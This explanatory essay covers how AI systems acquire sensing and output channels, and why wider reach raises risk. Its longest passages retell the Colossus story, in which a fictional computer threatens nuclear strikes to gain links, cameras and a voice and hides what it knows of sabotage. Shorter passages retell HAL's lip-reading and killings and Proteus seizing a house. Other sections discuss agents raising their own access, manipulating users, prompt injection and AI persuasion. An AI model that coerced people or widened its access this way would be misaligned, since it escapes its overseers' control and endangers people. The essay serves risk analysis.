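# How AI systems gain sensing and output channels, and why wider reach matters for risk

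## What counts as a channel, and how a model is given one

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that computes an output from an input, usually after its developers have trained it on many examples. A large language model, the kind behind most chatbots, takes in text and returns text. On its own, it cannot see the room its user is in or phone anyone. It can receive information about the present or change something in the world only through some connection to its surroundings.

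A channel is any route by which information enters an AI system or its output reaches something outside it. Sensing channels bring information in, such as through a camera, a microphone, a web search or access to a mailbox. Output channels let the system affect people or machines, such as through speech, email, a broadcast or a command. Channels matter for safety because a system's reach can grow while its model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of an external service that carries out an operation the model could otherwise only describe. Operators may also widen a system's access over time, so its limits on the first day are incomplete evidence of its limits a year later. More access does not necessarily mean more danger, since some additions are irrelevant to the task and others help people monitor the system or recover from its errors.

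Most channels belong to the system rather than to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) illustrates the difference with GPT-5 and ChatGPT, two names that people often use interchangeably. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can reach.

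### Three ways of connecting a model

Before a bare text model runs, software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model computes on these vectors and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At this stage, the model's only channels are the box where the user types and the screen that shows the output.

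Since the model computes on vectors, developers can extend it by **training on another modality**. A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or audio. To add images, developers typically cut each picture into small squares and use an encoder, a separate piece of trained software, to turn each square into a vector of the length the model accepts. Sound works in much the same way, with short slices of a recording instead of squares. Developers then train the model on pictures and recordings matched with text until a photograph of a dog affects its output roughly as a written description of the dog would. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least nine modalities that general-purpose systems can handle, including robotic actions and representations of proteins.

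New modalities can also be used for output. The model in *Magma* (2025) takes a series of images and a written task, and outputs only tokens. For "book a hotel", the tokens name an action such as a click and give its position on the screen. For "close the drawer", they encode how far a robot's hand should move and turn along each axis and, in some cases, whether the gripper is open. The model represents these movements with 256 tokens already in its vocabulary that language models rarely use. A modality only makes a channel possible. The robot moves only when a controller converts the tokens into motion, and a model trained on images receives a view of a room only when someone connects a camera.

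Text remains the most common input. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed AI systems, found that 93% of the 29 systems it compared accepted text, but the largest planned growth was in images, video and other non-text data.

A **pipeline** gets a similar result without retraining the text model. A speech recogniser turns a caller's voice into text, the text model produces a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The system can therefore hold a telephone conversation even though the model handles only text. A plain transcript keeps the caller's words but loses most other information, such as the tone of voice or a second person speaking in the background. However, the text passed between the stages is a written record that a person or a filter can inspect.

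The most flexible connection is the **tool call**. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify its surroundings. The model returns a structured request in a format its developers trained it to use, and a surrounding program executes the request. A model that handles only text can do this (*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, 2026). In principle, the model can then use anything that a computer can operate, from a calendar to a robot.

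### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "email Ana that I am late" into an assistant with two tools, one that looks up contacts and one that sends mail. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the loop such an assistant would follow, and its sample code includes a `send_email` function with fields for the recipient and the body.

1. The application sends the model the user's sentence and a description of both tools: what each is called, what it is for and which fields it needs.
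2. Ana's address does not appear in the sentence, so the model returns a request for the contact lookup, with "Ana" as the name to find.
3. The application runs the lookup in the user's address book and sends the address back to the model, along with the earlier text.
4. The model returns a request for `send_email`, with Ana's address in one field and a short message in the other.
5. The application hands the message to the mail server and returns a confirmation to the model, which produces a last line for the user: Ana has the message.

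The model never connects to the mail server itself. The application holds the password and runs the code, so it is the natural place for a limit. It could show the draft to the user before sending, or discard any message to an address outside the company. OpenAI also lets developers restrict a model to some of its tools or turn off tool calls entirely. The model's output also depends on what the application returns. If the application wrongly returns a confirmation, the user will probably read that the message to Ana was sent when it wasn't.

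An agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop of this kind, with the program carrying out the actions that the model's output calls for. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a standard definition of an agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions", which has the same two parts as the distinction between sensing and output channels. How often the loop stops for a person is a separate matter, which Stein calls autonomy. Developers configured Siri and Alexa to seek the user's input at most steps, whereas a user can set Claude Code, a programming agent, to work through many steps from one instruction. The same mail tool may or may not require confirmation before it sends a message.

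### Perception, reasoning and action

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brought together about 140 experts for a workshop on how to classify the tools AI agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released that August, sorts tools by what they let a model do.

| Purpose | Types of tool | Examples |
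|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, monitoring, graphical interfaces, voice, internet search, the physical world |
| Reasoning | Planning, analysis, resource management | Task decomposition, calculators, simulations, scratchpads, memory |
| Action | Authentication, computer use, running code, software and physical extensions, contact with people and other agents | Logins, digital wallets, website interactions, calendars, social media, robotic arms, laboratory tools, phone calls |

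Perception tools correspond to sensing channels and action tools to output channels. Many reasoning tools, such as calculators, need not connect to anything outside the system. The scheme came out of a workshop and is not a standard. Participants also proposed several other ways to sort tools, such as by the severity of possible harm or by how easily people can monitor their use.

The categories also overlap more than a table suggests. Graphical interfaces appear under both perception and action. A phone call counts as action, though the system making it also has to listen. An internet search counts as perception, even though it involves sending a query to someone else's computer. Another table from NIST sorts systems by what they may do and where they do it. An agent that can only read may work in a trusted setting, such as a company's own database, or an untrusted one, such as the open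 web. An agent with permission to write may be confined to a trusted collection of code or have free use of a computer connected to the internet.

Stein applies the division into perception, reasoning and action to publicly available tools, and also distinguishes narrow tools from general-purpose ones. Action tools have taken a growing share of use. A narrow tool does one kind of thing, such as transferring a particular cryptocurrency. A general-purpose tool opens an unrestricted environment, such as a web browser or a command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. The two kinds differ in what they add to an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take with its tools. ChatGPT, for example, can reach a user's files in Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through a tool that runs code and has the right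 access key. If an operator removes only the Drive tool, ChatGPT can still reach the files in the other two ways.

### Ability and affordance

If the assistant in the example loses its mail tool, the model can still write a message to Ana, perhaps a very persuasive one, but it has no way to send it, so the message stays on the user's screen.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call those means affordances, which they define as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. They distinguish between a system's absolute capabilities (what it could do given any affordances), its contextual capabilities (what it can do now with the affordances it has), and its reachable capabilities (what it can do once it has used those affordances to obtain others). In their example of a reachable capability,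 a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a browser but no mail tool might still be able to send Ana her message, if it could get into a webmail account. An inspector who looked only at the list of tools could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant had no way to send email.

A permission is a grant from a user, an operator or a device that lets a system use a given channel. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), whose policy scheme is built on affordances and permissions, describe a system that has the technical access to read posts on a social media site but is not authorised to publish any. A system may also be authorised to publish but have no access to the site.

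Writers use the word "capability" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines "capabilities" as the actions that a system can execute with the tools it has. Under that definition, an agent without a mail tool lacks the capability to send email. Sharkey and colleagues would say that it has the absolute capability but lacks the affordance.

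### Who can add a channel

The model's developer has the widest choice of channels, because adding a modality to the model itself takes further training. Developers also build tools into their products. According to Stein, Anthropic added a ready-made Google Calendar tool to its chatbot Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT in August.

Users and operators (those who run a system for others) add channels by switching them on. A user who enables the Google Drive tool in ChatGPT gives the system a new source of information without writing code, and a business can connect an assistant to its customer records.

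Outside contributors released a Google Calendar connection on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 5 December 2024, months before either company released an official one. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a small program called a server offers one or more tools in a common format, so a stranger's server can extend an agent even if the agent's developer has never heard of the server.

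The agent itself can be the fourth party that adds channels. A tool is code, so an agent that can write and run code can make one. Stein notes that agents that create their own tools expand their action space without human effort, although people still conceive many of the tools that agents help to write. Access to accounts can have a similar effect. Stix and colleagues observe that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage login credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of access. They also consider future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. In that case, the user would grant the access, but it would be hard to say whether the user or the agent had added the channel.

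### The question of the safer half

Sensing seems safer than acting. A program that only reads a mailbox doesn't send or delete anything, and Stein accordingly describes agents with sensor-style tools and no tools to act as limited in their direct impact.

Sensing channels, however, also admit whatever other people put into them. In prompt injection, someone plants text, images or sound in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Stein argues that an agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter such material, though it can act on a malicious instruction only if it also has a tool to act with. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) goes further and treats every component of an agent, including its memory and tools, as an interface that expands both what the agent can do and what attackers can exploit. Channels can also affect bystanders,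 people whom a system senses or contacts without their having agreed to deal with it. For example, a microphone can record a bystander's conversation even if the system never speaks.

The following cases from fiction, experiments, products and law test whether a system that can only see and hear is safer than one that can speak and act, or whether the danger depends on which combination of channels a system has.

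## Colossus, the fictional computer that orders its own cameras and voice

Colossus is a fictional computer that controls the nuclear missiles of the United States and uses them to take over the world. The British writer D. F. Jones invented it for his novel *Colossus* (1966), and Joseph Sargent directed the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The machine acquires its channels one at a time, and people install nearly all of them. The story is not evidence of how a real system would behave, but its plot amounts to an argument that a system with one powerful enough output can obtain every other channel it seeks. The story includes enough detail for readers to check whether that follows.

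### What the machine starts with

Early in the film, the US president announces on television that a machine has taken over the country's defence. He explains that human mistakes have become too dangerous and that a computer feels no fear or anger. Charles Forbin, the chief designer, then describes its more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices, which monitor radio, television, microwave, laser and satellite transmissions. Staff type messages to Colossus on a keyboard, and it replies in text on a scrolling display. Its main output is the missiles. Christopher Noessel analyses the technology in science-fiction films on his blog, Sci-fi Interfaces. In his post *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, he notes that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them.

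Soon after activation, Colossus displays the words "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. When officials want to know where Guardian is, they ask Colossus, which gives a more precise position than the CIA had. As Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) recounts it, Forbin explains that Colossus can use information that would mean nothing to the CIA. At this point Colossus still has only its original channels, but it has got more information out of them than its owners expected.

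### The link to Guardian

Colossus next asks for a connection to Guardian, in a message that reads more like an order than a request. Forbin at first suspects a prank by his team. He replies that no facilities are available and tells the machine not to repeat the request. Half an hour passes without another request, and the staff conclude they are still in charge.

The president later approves the link anyway, before anyone has made a threat. He wants to find out what the Soviet machine can do, and his officials believe they can stop Colossus from sending it anything secret. In the novel, Forbin agrees because the request seems to fit the computer's defence mission.

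The link is both a sensing channel and an output channel. The two machines begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour and soon communicate in a language that no human can read, so people can no longer monitor what they exchange. Colossus can now coordinate with a computer that controls a second arsenal. The American and Soviet leaders worry that the machines are trading secrets and agree to cut the link.

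Colossus first looks for another route, and the control room can follow the search on its screens, according to film reviewer Jovial Jay's review, *Colossus*. It then demands the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The two sides hurry to reconnect the machines. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. Noessel points out that the Soviet technicians had been trying to comply but were too slow.

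The exchange is more explicit in the novel, where the computers refuse to stop either missile until they have their link back. They then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

### Cameras, a terminal and a voice

Forbin travels to Europe for a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Kuprin. Colossus learns of it, and the machines order Forbin home. They also order Soviet agents to kill Kuprin and threaten to attack Moscow if the agents refuse. Colossus can therefore act through people on another continent before it has any cameras in Forbin's workplace.

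Forbin becomes a prisoner at the Colossus Programming Office. Colossus threatens more launches, so the staff install cameras with microphones around the grounds and in the missile silos. Colossus can turn the cameras and zoom in, and it watches Forbin closely enough to try to correct how he mixes a martini. He gives it a tour of the building, which it had known only as an abstract network of nodes, as Noessel puts it in *Unity Vision*. Its original sensors picked up electronic transmissions, so two people talking in a room could presumably keep a secret. With the cameras and microphones, Colossus can study their faces, listen to them and check whether a technician has followed its orders.

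The staff also put an output terminal in Forbin's quarters, on a platform that rotates so the display can face him wherever he sits. The terminal lets Colossus address its prisoner at any hour, and Forbin is in no position to refuse. It adds little to what Colossus can do to the rest of the world.

People next build a speaker to Colossus's specifications. Until then, an operator usually typed what Forbin dictated, and the answer appeared as text. With a synthetic voice and the microphones, Colossus can hold a conversation without an operator. No source describes Colossus launching another missile to get the speaker. After the destruction of the oil complex, it no longer needs to demonstrate the threat each time. Colossus uses its voice to announce that it has merged with Guardian and to order both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control.

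The last channel is a worldwide broadcast. Colossus has television cameras brought into the programming office so that Forbin can introduce it, and it also transmits its voice and graphics directly. TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes the broadcast's central line: "Obey me and live or disobey me and die." Until then, the two governments have kept Colossus's power secret. The Americans blamed a test missile that went off course, and the Soviets told the public that a meteorite had hit the town. The broadcast ends those cover stories and extends the threat from a few officials to everyone.

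### Did the missiles buy everything else?

In his humorous essay *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the AI researcher David Pynadath argues that Colossus hardly needs its superior intelligence. Because it controls the world's nuclear arsenal, it could have succeeded with a single rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X."

The rule explains most of the sequence. The staff restore the link because missiles are in the air, and they install the cameras because more missiles could follow. The terminal, the speaker and the broadcast all come after people have seen what happens when they refuse.

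Colossus first obtains its link to the Soviet computer without threatening to use its missiles. The president grants the link out of curiosity and for an advantage over a rival. It is arguably the most important addition in the story, because without it Colossus would have faced a second computer with its own missiles, and the Soviet government could have treated an American launch as an ordinary act of war. Once people cut the connection, Colossus could use its missiles to make them restore it.

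Pynadath's rule also depends on channels that it leaves out. The machine needs a way to tell people that it wants Y, so its threat depends on the harmless-looking text display. It also has to know whether X has handed Y over. If it could not see, it would have to rely on reports from the people it was threatening, who would have a strong reason to lie. The missiles also need people to maintain and aim them, a weakness that Forbin's team tries to exploit.

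### The private hours and the warhead plot

Before the surveillance begins, Forbin meets with his team unmonitored one last time. They agree that a colleague, Cleo Markham, will pose as his mistress and carry messages. Forbin then has to persuade Colossus that he needs time alone with her. When it asks how many times a week he requires a woman, he says every night, and it replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants. They settle on four visits a week. *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, describes how they also bargain over how much of each evening the computer may watch. The computer observes the couple at dinner and while they undress, looking for signs of deception, and then gives them privacy.

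Those hours are the only limit anyone in the film manages to place on Colossus's sensing after the cameras go in. Forbin negotiates for them with an argument about human needs, which Colossus accepts. The arrangement works for a while, and the team develops two plans.

In one plan, programmers feed Colossus a modified test program meant to overload it. The attempt fails, and Colossus has them executed outside their workplace. In the other plan, technicians replace the arming modules in the warheads with dummies during routine maintenance. The governments expect this to take three years. When Colossus orders them to re-aim the missiles, they see a chance to finish much sooner, because crews now have a reason to open every silo.

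The bedroom hides the planning, but technicians still have to swap the modules in the silos, which have cameras. Colossus watches them and lets them believe they are succeeding. During its broadcast, it reveals that it has known about the sabotage and blows up missile sites in both countries as punishment. By keeping quiet until then, it also learned how far the resistance reached. The missiles protect the surveillance, and they depend on it at least as much for their own protection.

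The novel has the same false romance and sabotage but a different punishment. Colossus detonates the tampered warhead and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. People still control the cameras at the start of the book, but later Forbin can no longer get privacy by giving an order. In the first chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, television cameras watch the public rooms and corridors of the White House. When the president wants to talk to Forbin privately, he tells an aide to "switch this damned thing off", and a red light above his office doors goes out.

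### HAL's camera and Proteus's terminal

Colossus gains both sensing and output channels, which two other films of the period treat separately. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and talks with its crew. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, begin to doubt its reliability and want to discuss disconnecting it. They shut themselves in a small pod and order HAL to rotate it. When nothing happens, they conclude that HAL can't hear them, and they speak freely. But HAL can still see them and reads their lips. It later kills Poole and cuts off the life support of the crew members in hibernation.

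HAL followed the astronauts' conversation by reading their lips through its camera. They had assumed that it received speech only through the microphone and that the camera gave it only pictures. HAL needed no new equipment to read lips, so an inventory of its sensors would not have warned them.

*Demon Seed* (1977) shows a machine that gains reach without any threat. Its computer, Proteus IV, asks its designer, Alex Harris, for a new terminal to study human beings. Harris refuses and switches off the communications link. Proteus takes over a spare terminal in Harris's house anyway, where he has put the doors, shutters and a basement laboratory under computer control. It locks his wife Susan inside and uses the laboratory to build a robot. When one of Harris's colleagues comes to check on her, Proteus sends him away with a synthetic image and voice of Susan.

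The terminal is dangerous because of everything Harris has connected to it. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities fits Proteus better than it fits Colossus, because Proteus uses one connection to take control of a house and then uses the house to get a robot, while Colossus mostly makes people build things for it.

### Noessel's analysis of the interface

Noessel reviews Colossus as a piece of design and praises some of its features. It handles ordinary language well. A teletype sound alerts people nearby to new messages, and its printers leave a paper record. The cameras swivel and carry red lights, which show people in the room where the machine is looking. Noessel contrasts this with the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so must behave as if one always is. He adds that a machine could use such lights to deceive people,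 and that they help only if they accurately show where it is looking. Some real cameras and wearable devices have recording lights for a similar purpose.

Even when the lights are accurate, they show only that a camera is pointing at someone. HAL's victims knew where the camera was but misjudged what HAL could learn from the picture. The 100,000 sensors on the world's communications give the people they monitor no signal at all.

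Noessel makes a similar complaint about the whole system. A good interface shows the system's state, but Colossus hides most of what it is doing, including its knowledge of the sabotage. He thinks its worst fault is that nobody can control it once it is turned on, and he argues that it should have had a panic button. He is also unimpressed by the film's shots from the machine's point of view, which lay a fixed pattern of lines and characters over the picture. In *Unity Vision* he prefers the final sequence, where the screen splits into several simultaneous views of Forbin. A system with many cameras can look at several things at once, so a light that marks one camera as active could make people wrongly think the system isn't watching through the others.

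### What the story takes for granted

The story gives Colossus a single, stable aim. Scott, who reviewed the film for *Strange Horizons*, explains that the machine must control humanity to secure peace, since humans cause wars. This explains how an instruction to prevent war could lead to tyranny, but not why Guardian, which the Soviet Union built for its own defense, should arrive at the same goal and merge with its rival. If the two had disagreed about whose country to protect, the link between them might have given the humans an ally.

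Viewers also have to accept that Colossus is almost never wrong. Noessel observes that the film describes the machine's intelligence more than it demonstrates it. The staff are impressed when Colossus switches to a backup after a satellite loses power, which he considers basic automation. Forbin says that the two computers are advancing science by centuries, and the audience has to trust him. Yet the plot works only if Colossus interprets thousands of feeds correctly and recognises sabotage. A machine that mistook ordinary repairs for sabotage would punish people who had obeyed it, giving them less reason to keep obeying.

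Finally, nobody can turn Colossus off. At the start of the film, Forbin walks out of the computer centre, closes it by remote control and floods the surrounding moat with radiation. Bowman can shut HAL down by removing its modules one by one, but Colossus has no modules that anyone can reach. Pynadath attributes the difference to who funded the machines, since HAL came from a space programme, while the military wanted a computer that no enemy could interfere with. In the novel, Forbin warns the president before activation that there is "no way of walking back", because the project is meant to create a machine that nobody can stop.

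Noessel finds this the least believable part of the film. In *Report Card*, he objects that neither the scientists nor the military seem to have considered what might go wrong, and he suggests that a few lines of dialogue about failed precautions would have fixed the problem. In *Colossus Computer Center*, he asks why nobody later uses Forbin's remote control to reopen the site, or sends soldiers to besiege it.

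## Early proposals to keep a machine's channels few

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", eighteen years before Jones published *Colossus*, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked how to build a thinking machine. He wrote that the surest way would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which he said would seriously endanger ordinary citizens.

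In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing considered building a complete mechanical person but dropped the idea, mainly because it was impractical rather than because it was dangerous. The machine would be enormous, the work would be far too slow, and the creature would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He proposed to begin instead with a brain that had more or less no body and could at most see, speak and hear. Among the subjects on which to exercise it, he liked chess and cryptography partly because they need little contact with the outside world. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the report remained unpublished in his lifetime, and his famous 1950 paper was its successor.

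Turing's plan leaves out the wheels and hands but may keep the camera and microphone. Later writers who worried about far more capable machines also focused on limiting what the machine could do, and wrote less about what it could take in.

### A machine that only answers questions

The best-known proposal of this kind is the oracle, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises an oracle as an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom contrasts it with a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. If the task were to stop a river flooding, an oracle would return a plan, while a genie would start building the dam. An earlier journal article, *Thinking inside the box*, defines an oracle in nearly the same way and warns that even this narrow approach presents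 considerable challenges.

Designers can restrict an oracle further. *From Superinelligence* [sic], a set of online notes on the book, lists oracles that deal with only one domain, such as mathematics, and oracles that may answer only with a yes, a no or a probability. Another variant refuses to answer if it predicts that the answer would lead to disaster. People could also use an oracle they don't trust if they ask for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the prime factors of a very long number, which anyone can check by multiplying them together. If they can't check an answer, they could ask several oracles the same question and compare the answers. These measures do little to restrain the oracle's owner, who could gain a great deal of power from a working oracle and might use its answers foolishly.

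The definition also does not specify the oracle's inputs. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that question-answering cannot be separated from the machinery that makes good answers possible. Its example is a person who is asked the time and answers in a second, hardly noticing that the answer depends on a watch, the money that bought it, and the skill of turning one's head, learned in infancy. An oracle asked about the present state of the world likewise needs some way of sensing it. Colossus, with its 100,000 sensors and text display, would be close to an oracle without its missiles.

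### Chalmers's argument about leaks

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered having developers create advanced AI inside a simulated world with no way out. He thought an AI with a body might compete with people for space and energy, and could physically injure them. Inside a simulation, it could act freely without physically affecting anything outside, while developers observed its behavior.

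Chalmers then argued that a perfect version of this would be impossible, or at least pointless, because people could learn nothing from a system that leaked no information. To be useful or even interesting to people, a system must at least be observable, and observing it moves information from the simulated world into the real one, where it affects what the observers think and do.

He made a similar argument about information entering the system. A system that knew about its makers and could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if they gave it more access, and they might agree. Even without talking to them, a system far more intelligent than any human could learn a good deal of human psychology from human texts, and then behave in whatever way would lead its observers to give it more access. A leakproof design would also have to keep out information about people. Today's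 language models fail that condition before anyone connects them to a tool, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

Chalmers's argument against a total seal is convincing, but it does little to establish how much harm a small leak would cause. In his sense, a single "yes" about a theorem and an hour of conversation with a lonely person are both leaks. Nobody can test his claim that containment would fail, because it concerns machines far beyond human intelligence, but researchers can test how much influence passes through an ordinary text channel now.

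### How far text alone can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured effects as the difference from that group.

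The human persuaders were increasingly hard to beat. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
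|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then produced a shift of 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

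The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This gives some support to restricting an oracle's output, but the restricted AI still persuaded people as much as the coached debaters did.

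In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

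The study shows that AI models can persuade when someone tells them to. The researchers chose the positions, instructed the models to argue for them and supplied the strategy. They did not test whether a model would try to persuade people for ends of its own, and none of the positions was that the model should have more access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems might influence the people who audit them, but only as a concern raised in the wider literature. Participants also gave up very little by changing their minds about a policy, whereas an engineer deciding whether to connect a system to the internet has more at stake and can take time to decide and ask a colleague. On the other hand, that engineer might talk to the system every day for a year, and nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations.

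The experiments tested influence through text but not speech. The researchers also supplied the audience, and they point out that outside a study, a persuasive system still has to get past logins and identity checks before it can reach anyone.

### A circuit that became a radio

To keep a machine's channels few, its designers must also know which channels it has. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) described an electronic circuit that acquired a sensor nobody had designed.

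Layzell had built what he called an evolvable motherboard, a circuit board covered in a triangular grid of electronic switches. Components plugged into the grid, and the switches determined how they connected. A computer could set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second, creating a new circuit each time. In this experiment the components were ten transistors.

The computer ran an evolutionary algorithm, which generated sets of switch settings, tested each set on the real board, scored the resulting circuit and combined the settings of the best circuits to make the next generation. The aim was to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Layzell wanted to find out whether the algorithm could produce an oscillator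 without one.

Ten transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate. In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the algorithm had nothing to select. He therefore also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if the signal was noise. For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f_target* the desired 25 kHz and *k* a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency is close to 1 when the output is steady. A circuit with an output below 60 Hz scored only *a*. Layzell chose that boundary so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply could not be mistaken for oscillation.

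Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws a voltage as it changes over time, some circuits that had earned high scores showed weak signals whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating stably. Each test took 20 samples over two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score.

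A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The board had both, though neither would have been on a parts list. The copper tracks printed on the board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch, which has an extremely high electrical resistance. A simple test supported this explanation. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up while the hand was there. If the person was earthed, the voltage fell.

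Other circuits had come to depend on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was attached, because current flowed to earth through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers never fully worked out how the successful ones functioned, and a simulation that included the stray electrical effects they expected to find did not oscillate.

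Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, and threads of metal grew between them as current flowed. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day he had an "ear" that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

The algorithm selected circuits only by their scores and was not designed to produce a radio. Bird and Layzell also set out what a device needs for this to happen: it must exist physically, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of disturbance. Engineers deliberately make ordinary digital chips fail the second condition by forcing each element towards a clear high or low voltage, so a language model running on them is unlikely to develop an aerial. The problem of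 inspection still carries over. The circuits scored well as oscillators, and their parts list showed transistors and switches, but neither revealed the radio. The researchers found it only because they measured what the circuits were doing.

### Speech from a motion sensor

Phones offer a more everyday example that doesn't involve evolution. A phone's gyroscope measures how the phone is turning, which is useful for games and for keeping pictures steady. In 2014, Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly showed in *Gyrophone* that it also works as a crude microphone. The chip contains a tiny vibrating mass that shifts when the phone rotates, and sound also shifts it slightly.

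Phone software could read the gyroscope at most 200 times a second, far too slowly for normal recording, which should have limited it to tones below 100 Hz. Higher tones still appeared in the readings as lower ones, just as a fast wheel on film can appear to turn slowly. A 280 Hz tone, for instance, appeared as 80 Hz. The result would not sound like speech to a person, but the researchers trained software to find patterns in it. The software recognised 65% of digits spoken by someone it had been trained on and at most 26% of those spoken by other people, which is still better than guessing. Combining readings from more than one phone in the same room raised the figure for a known speaker to 77%.

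At the time, neither Apple's nor Google's phone system required permission to use the gyroscope. An app that had been refused the microphone could still pick up parts of a conversation through the gyroscope, and some web pages could read the gyroscope too. HAL's crew made a similar mistake about the camera. The permission system sorted sensors by their intended use, but the information available depended on what the sensor physically responded to and how good the software was. Better software can therefore get more information from a sensor that has been in place for years.

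### What a short list of channels still achieves

A short list of channels is still useful. The radio circuit could receive a signal, but it had no transmitter or motor and could only use the signal to change the voltage on one wire. A persuasive oracle whose answers go to three researchers can persuade only those three. If its answers are also its only output, the researchers can store every one and review them when something seems odd, which is much harder with a system that also sends mail, runs code and makes calls.

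Limits also work better once people know what to limit. Michalevsky and colleagues recommended lowering the rate at which apps can read the gyroscope, which can be done in the phone's software without breaking existing apps. Bird and Layzell, who use an algorithm to design circuits, write that constraining it more tightly would make the circuits easier to understand but would also rule out the unconventional designs that made the method interesting.

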